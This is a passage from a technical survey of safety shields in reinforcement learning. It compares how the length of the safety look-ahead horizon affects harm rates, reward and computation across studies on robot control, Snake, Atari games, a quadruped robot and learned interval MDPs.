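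Most failures in the simulation happened because the solver did not find a valid plan. In 72 of the 83 unsafe runs with the terminal condition, the solver failed to satisfy the condition while the arm was still in a state that the network rated as safe. The carry-over proof assumes that the planner can always find or reuse a valid plan, but a numerical solver may fail to do so when the safety value changes abruptly from one state to the next. Making the condition stricter to allow for errors in the network can make a valid plan even harder to find.

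None of these robots shared its space with another moving agent. To account for one, the calculation would have to include that agent's position and its worst possible moves. This would add dimensions, and the method already has difficulty with six.

### High-probability guarantees for noisy systems

A single simulation of a backup policy proves little when the outcome is random. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate the backup policy many times and draw a box around the simulated states at each future step. The boxes form a tube that will probably contain the real path. The learned policy may act if the whole tube is safe and its last box lies inside the terminal set.

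Li and Bastani's theorem covers one step at a time. If the backup policy can probably bring the agent back to safety from its present state, it can probably also do so from the next one, apart from a small chance that the samples were misleading. They point out that they cannot guarantee safety over an endless run, because a large disturbance may push the agent into an unsafe state at any step.

Even this limited guarantee takes many samples. For a four-dimensional system, their formula requires about 600,000 simulated paths to ensure with 99% confidence that the chance of leaving the box at any given step is at most 1%. The formula underestimates the complexity of boxes, and correcting this roughly doubles the number. In their experiments they used 1,500 paths, computed the tube once from a fixed starting point, and reused it everywhere. The theorem does not cover these shortcuts. Still,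 the shield prevented all harm in three simulated tasks, while a shield that ignored the noise was only slightly safer than none. In the hardest task, the new shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that learns a model of the robot's movement from experience, so it does not need a known one. The learned model also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. For each of the next *N* steps, the shield calculates, without sampling, an ellipsoid that should contain the robot's state with a chosen probability. The designer has to supply a backup controller and its terminal set.

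This guarantee covers a run of fixed length. If the shield allows a risk of 0.01% at each step, the total risk is at most 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000. For an endless run, the tolerances have to shrink over time, as they do in *RECREG*. With the sequence Goodall suggests and a total limit of 1%, the tolerance is about one in a billion by the thousandth step. A smaller tolerance takes no more computation, because it only enlarges the ellipsoids. But it makes the shield more cautious, since larger ellipsoids are less likely to fit inside the safe region.

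The guarantee also depends on predictions being close to Gaussian, even for very rare outcomes. In the obstacle tasks, simulated states failed a statistical test for a Gaussian distribution at every step from 12 to 20. The ellipsoids are also too small for systems with several dimensions. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid that should contain 99.99% of outcomes contains only about 99.2%. This matters less for a simple limit such as a maximum angle, which the system still has about a 0.01% chance of crossing at any one step.

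In all ten test tasks, the shielded agent was completely safe by the end of training, although it had some violations early on, before its model was accurate. Among the completely safe methods, it earned or tied for the highest reward in seven tasks. In one of these, a hopping robot task, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing and the robot earned its 1,000 points for staying upright.

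A smaller *N* reduces computation time but gives the backup controller fewer steps to return to the terminal set, so the shield rejects more actions. In the cart-pole task, choosing an action took about 1.1 seconds with *N* = 10 and 6.5 seconds with *N* = 100.

### Controlling a long-term probability one step at a time

Another approach is to calculate the long-term probability of staying safe in advance, and then control how it changes from moment to moment. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, do this for systems with Gaussian noise. Let *F*(*s*) be the probability that the agent stays safe for the next *h* units of time from state *s*, and let ε be the accepted risk. At every moment, the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

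expected rate of change of *F* ≥ −α (*F* − (1 − ε))

where α sets how quickly the agent may use up its margin. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, an agent with *F* = 0.95 may let it fall by at most 0.05 per unit of time. At *F* = 0.9 it may not let *F* fall on average, and below that it has to raise it.

Most of the computation happens before deployment, when the designer estimates *F* by simulation or dynamic programming. During operation, the controller only has to check the current action. For many systems this check is a simple linear condition, so the planning horizon can be as short as one step while *h* is much longer. In the Pac-Man experiments, by contrast, the safety horizon was shorter than the planning horizon.

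Wang, Jing and colleagues tested the rule on a system with a trap. The state was a single number that started at 3 and had to stay above 1. Below 1.5, the controls stopped working and the state drifted towards 1, so a state such as 1.4 was still safe but hard to escape from. They set *h* to 10 and ε to 0.1, and had the controller take the riskiest actions that the rule allowed. The average probability of staying safe remained at about 80%, whereas it fell to zero with three other rules, which covered only the immediate future. The 80% is below the required 90%, probably because no action can satisfy the rule once noise has pushed the system into the trap. In a similar test without the trap, the controller kept the probability close to 90%.

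They prove that if the controller always satisfies the rule, then at every moment the agent has a probability of at least 1 − ε of staying safe for the next *h* units of time. Like other limits on the risk within a fixed period, this guarantee does not limit the total risk over a longer run.

A fatal accident also breaks the theorem's assumption that the controller can always satisfy the rule. Suppose an agent at the junction of the blind alley follows a step-by-step version with *h* = 10 and ε = 0.1, which lets *F* fall by up to half its margin above 0.9. At the junction, *F* is 1, so it may fall to 0.95. If *q* = 0.3, entering would reduce it to 0.7, and the rule keeps the agent out. If *q* = 0.01, entering reduces it only to 0.99, so the agent may enter. Each time it returns unharmed, *F* is 1 again and the rule allows another trip. The probability of surviving eleven trips is 89.5%, below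 the promised 90%. The rule cannot correct this, because no action can raise *F* after a fatal collision. To limit the risk of permanent harm, the agent has to track the risk it has already taken.

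## Experiments that vary the horizon

Two studies from 2026 varied only the safety horizon. In one, shields with a short horizon sometimes had no effect on the agent. In the other, lengthening it made a walking robot more reliable, but only up to a horizon of about half a second.

### A shield that learns the probabilities

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, studies an agent that is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. As the agent explores, the program counts each action's outcomes and calculates a range for every probability, which gives an interval MDP. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from the latest ranges. The shield allows an action if the risk of harm within *h* steps is at most 5%, assuming the worst probabilities in the ranges and the safest behaviour afterwards. If no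 action meets this limit, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

The researchers tried ten values of *h* in five small environments and repeated each training run 100 times. Each cell of the table gives the trained agent's average reward, followed by its probability of coming to harm during an episode.

| *h* | Crossroads | Gravity | Sinkholes | Antlion | Aircraft |
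|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% | 48.50 / 3.3% | 6.42 / 3.1% | 14.50 / 8.2% |
| 12 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 23.16 / 33.3% | 54.81 / 3.4% | 5.90 / 3.8% | 14.78 / 8.2% |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% | 56.31 / 3.7% | 5.71 / 4.2% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% | 57.12 / 3.4% | 4.67 / 4.9% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% | 56.35 / 3.7% | 4.39 / 4.4% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
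| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 4.0% | 57.05 / 3.7% | 5.27 / 4.4% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
| 125 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.21 / 2.7% | 57.09 / 3.7% | 5.37 / 4.0% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
| 150 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 3.81 / 2.5% | 57.07 / 3.9% | 5.14 / 3.6% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
| 175 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 2.90 / 2.0% | 57.19 / 3.7% | 5.42 / 3.6% | 14.89 / 8.3% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% | 57.18 / 3.6% | 5.33 / 3.1% | 14.89 / 8.3% |

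In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. When the shield's horizon was 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and came to harm 40.1% of the time, the same rate as with no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the shield blocked that road and the risk fell to zero. The danger apparently lies mostly near the end of the road. If it were spread evenly, it would be about 0.5% per step, and a shield with a 12-step horizon would have calculated a 6% risk and blocked the road.

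In Gravity, every increase in the horizon made the agent safer but less successful. The agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. With *h* = 6, it crashed in 47.1% of episodes, even though the shield limited the risk over any six steps to 5% whenever possible. The small risks added up over each episode, as they do with any shield that does not track the risk already taken. With *h* = 200, the agent rarely crashed but earned almost nothing.

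Much of that lost reward came from uncertainty about the probabilities. With a shield given the true probabilities, the agent earned an average reward of 19.86 at a 4.5% risk. With the learned shield at *h* = 100, the risk was similar (4.0%), but the average reward was only 8.27. The learned shield assumes the worst case at every step, so its overestimate of the risk compounds as the horizon grows.

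The horizon mattered much less in the two environments with nearby, stationary dangers. In Sinkholes, where the agent may slip into holes, the risk stayed between 3.3% and 3.9%, while the reward rose by about 8 points as the horizon grew from 6 to 25 steps and then levelled off. In Antlion, where the agent has to get past a predator that does not move, the risk was lowest at the shortest and longest horizons. The table reports only averages, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

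Aircraft is the only environment with another moving agent, a plane that changes altitude at random. The horizon made almost no difference there, for two reasons. Episodes end after 20 steps, so a longer horizon adds nothing. The shield also seldom found an action it could rate as safe enough, so it mostly allowed the actions closest to the safest one. Learning how the other plane moves took more data than learning about fixed obstacles. The results therefore give little information about how far a shield should look ahead among random agents.

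### A safety critic for a walking robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, October 2026) uses a neural network to predict whether a four-legged robot will fall. The paper writes *H* for the number of steps the prediction covers, but this number is a safety horizon, *h*.

The network, called a safety critic, learns from simulated walks. The program labels each moment safe if the robot does not fall within the next *h* steps and unsafe otherwise. Five critics learn separately, and the robot relies on their more pessimistic predictions. Before each action, a filter estimates how the action would change the predicted safety, and corrects the action slightly if safety would fall too quickly. The critic returns a single number whatever the value of *h*, so a longer horizon takes no extra time while the robot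 is walking.

Ju and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, where 50 steps cover one second. They trained each version of the robot five times on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its actions or random pushes twice as strong as normal.

| *h* | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | Short-sighted; more falls under strong disturbances |
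| 10 | 0.2 seconds | More robust than no critic; not singled out in the paper |
| 25 | 0.5 seconds | Best or nearly best success rate in most conditions |
| 50 | 1 second | Over-cautious; lower reward and sometimes a lower success rate |

The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact success rates. All four versions were more robust than a robot without a critic.

The shortest horizon is weak because a robot may take several more steps after a push or a bad step before it falls, so a one-step critic warns too late. In a separate test, Ju and colleagues' critic first predicted a fall about 30 steps in advance on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, but it classified only about 60% of episodes correctly.

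They suggest that the critic is harder to train for the longest horizon. Whether the robot falls within a second depends partly on future pushes and the ground ahead, so the same state can lead to different labels. The critic may then overfit to the training conditions and predict danger too often on unfamiliar ground, causing the filter to change actions that were safe.

The training method already gives less weight to distant falls. Each additional step before the fall reduces the weight of an unsafe label by 5%, so a fall 10 steps ahead counts 60% as much as an immediate one, a fall 25 steps ahead 28%, and a fall 50 steps ahead 8%. The 50-step critic still did worse than the 25-step one.

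The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. Ju and colleagues report success and reward for each horizon, not how often each version raised a false alarm. More training data or a more varied training course might make a 50-step critic useful. The result therefore shows a limit of this way of learning to predict falls, and an exact calculation over 50 steps would not have the same problem. (The paper's list of settings also gives a horizon of 5, which is not one of the four lengths it compares.)

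### How far a shield could look in Snake

Earlier experiments mainly measured how much computation a longer safety horizon requires. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) did this in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, using a two-player version of the game Snake. The first snake to eat five apples of its own colour wins, and a snake that collides with the other loses.

The snakes choose a direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each direction the snake could take at the next crossing. The calculation covers everything the other snake might do before then, and everything both snakes might do for *h* further steps. It models the opponent as random, with known probabilities that depend on the opponent's position. The shield then blocks directions that are too risky compared with the safest one, using the threshold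 δ described earlier.

Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these calculations for horizons from 10 to 29, with snakes of two lengths. The time grew exponentially with the horizon. On a laptop, every calculation up to *h* = 17 took less than a second. At *h* = 20, the average time was below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. Near *h* = 30, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest calculations took minutes.

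The worst-case time rose from one second to three over three steps, or by a factor of about 1.4 per step. By comparison, Pac-Man's look-ahead tree can grow by a factor of 324 per step. Snake has only one opponent, and both snakes spend most of their time in corridors with no choice to make. The length of the snakes hardly affected the time. Longer snakes can lie across the map in many more ways, but the shield considers only positions that can follow from the present one.

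With *h* = 15, the learning agent had no collisions during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while an agent that trained and played without one won 54. That difference is far too large to be chance. But Könighofer and colleagues measured wins at only one horizon, so a ten-step shield might have done just as well.

In the 2022 paper that extends this work, Könighofer and colleagues also removed the shield after training. They used a more aggressive agent, which earned points for cutting off its opponent, and a shield that limited the risk to 1% where possible. The table gives wins in 1,000 games.

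| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

Agents trained with the shield never experienced the collisions it prevented, so they did not learn to avoid them. Penalising blocked actions helped only partly, perhaps because the penalty came several steps before any collision would have occurred. All the agents did about equally well when the shield was in place during play. The shield therefore has to be fast enough to use whenever the agent acts, but the paper gives no upper limit on how long a calculation may take, so the agent must be able to wait if one is late.

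### Atari games and shallow mistakes

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, tested which mistakes a very short look-ahead can prevent. They wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat, and checked seven trained agents against them. Each check consisted of 30 runs that differed in how long the agent waited before it started to play. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property were safe in all 30 runs, and 24 of the properties were violated by all seven agents.

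The shield looks a few steps ahead by running the actual game. It first tries the actions that the agent would choose. If these lead to a violation, it backtracks and searches for sequences that stay safe for the whole look-ahead. The agent then takes the first action of the safe sequence that it rates most highly. If no sequence is safe, the agent takes the action it would have chosen without the shield.

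This is a much easier task than the three-step guarantee in Pac-Man. These games are deterministic after the random start, so the shield only has to find one safe sequence, rather than a reply to every move an enemy might make.

Giacobbe and colleagues called a property "shallow" if the agent could always have prevented a violation by acting differently within the last ten frames. Overheating is an example, because the agent only has to stop firing to prevent it. A look-ahead of three steps was enough to fix all the shallow properties. With five steps, two agents, DQN and IQN, satisfied every shallow property in all 30 runs. The shield also fixed some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied most of the time.

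However, the DQN agent had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and the IQN agent had none on 21. One property requires the player in Bowling to hit at least one pin. The ball takes hundreds of frames to reach the pins, so by the time a miss is five steps away, the player can no longer prevent it.

The computation needed for the shield grows exponentially with the look-ahead. With up to 18 actions at each step, there are up to about 5,800 sequences of three actions, 1.9 million of five, and 10<sup>251</sup> of 200. Trying the agent's own choice first avoids most of this work in safe positions, but not where the agent is about to make a mistake with distant consequences.

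In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) extended the look-ahead with a learned model of the game and learned safety critics. The agent uses the model to simulate 512 continuations of 15 steps each. The critics then estimate the harm that may follow the last simulated step, which is meant to extend the horizon to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If fewer than about 99% of the continuations look safe, a backup policy takes over.

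| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield reduced violations during training by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest. Goodall and Belardinelli call these results preliminary because they trained each agent only once. They also did not vary the horizon or test the shield without the critics, so the experiment does not show whether looking beyond 15 steps helped.

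The critics may have contributed little, because the shield treats a continuation as unsafe only if its predicted cost is at least 97% of the cost of a guaranteed violation. If the 15 simulated steps are harmless and the critics correctly estimate a 90% chance of harm soon afterwards, the continuation still counts as safe.

### Comparing the designs

These experiments differ in what they varied, in how the other agents moved, and in whether a longer horizon took more time.

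| Study | Values of *h* | Safety compared across horizons? | Other agents | Time at longer horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 6 to 200 | Yes | One random plane, in one of five environments | Not reported |
| Ju and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Yes | None | No increase while walking |
| Könighofer and colleagues | 10 to 29 | No, games played only at 15 | One opponent, modelled as random | Exponential growth |
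| Giacobbe and colleagues | Up to 5 | Yes | Game characters, not random after the start | Exponential growth |

None of these experiments shows how safety depends on *h* when several agents move at random. The Snake experiment had a suitable opponent but measured safety at only one horizon. The aircraft test had short episodes and a shield that could rarely apply its limit. The Pac-Man experiment had four random agents but kept both horizons fixed.

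A fair test would give every version of the planner the same total time per move for its safety check and search, because a longer check leaves less time to find a good plan. A longer safety horizon could then make an agent less safe, if the smaller search led it into positions where no action passes the check.

Studies of the planning horizon *H* have come closer to comparing horizons at equal computational effort. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) kept the amount of search constant and limited the depth of the search tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited. Depth made little difference in most environments. Even in Go and the puzzle game Sokoban, agents that trained with a two-step tree learned reasonably well. This fits the earlier result that a good estimate of what follows the last step can replace many steps of planning. The finding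 concerns performance, and the tasks had no separate limit on harm.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the safety of three planners given equal computing time. The new planner repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem, and the other two sample many possible plans. All three had fewer violations with longer horizons. With a ten-step horizon, the new planner violated its limits in 21% of episodes and the others in 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. At 20 and 30 steps, there were too few violations to compare the planners.

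But that study trained a separate model for each horizon, using sequences of matching length, so the improvement may have come from a better model as much as from the longer plan. Thomas and colleagues' comparison of *H* = 5 with *H* = 10 has a similar weakness.

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) measured computation time and safety for simulated vehicles. Every method took longer to compute as the planning horizon grew. Only the method that also controlled the long-term probability of staying safe reached the required safety with a horizon short enough to compute in real time. This agrees with the experiments on terminal conditions, in which a planner with information about the distant future needed to plan fewer steps ahead to be safe.

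### Choosing the horizon state by state

A fixed horizon has to be long enough for the most difficult state the agent may meet, so it wastes computation in most other states. The Snake timings allow a rough estimate of how much time a variable horizon could save. Suppose one crossing in ten needs a 20-step check that takes 3 seconds, and the rest need only 10 steps. At a growth rate of 1.4 per step, a 10-step check takes about 0.1 seconds. Choosing the right horizon at each crossing would reduce the average from 3 seconds to about 0.4. The slowest decision would still take 3 seconds, so this would not help a robot that has to meet a deadline at every step.

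The Snake shield already adapts its look-ahead slightly. It always covers *h* steps beyond the next crossing, so its look-ahead is longer when the snake enters a long corridor.

*Learning for Adaptive Real-time Search* (Bulitko, 2004) describes an early method that chooses its search depth afresh in each state and combines this with a learned estimate of each state's value. Bulitko reported that learning converged 5 to 30 times faster. This speedup is for the whole algorithm, which also included a new way of learning the estimate and a setting that controls how much the agent explores. It measures the speed of learning and does not translate directly into time saved per decision.

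*Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) uses the current value estimate to set the horizon, searching further ahead where the estimate is poor than where it is good. The paper proves that this reduces the computation needed to find the best policy, and reports good results in a maze and in Atari games. The proof assumes that the planner already knows the best achievable values, at least approximately. The paper leaves open whether an adaptive horizon can always do better than the best fixed one.

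Both methods aim at higher reward or faster learning, and neither was tested for safety. To be safe, a planner also needs a signal to look further before it has found any danger. At the junction of the blind alley, entering the alley passes every safety check of six steps or fewer, so a rule that extends the search only when a short check fails would let the agent in. A learned critic could supply the signal, but only if its training included agents that had entered the alley and met the ghost.
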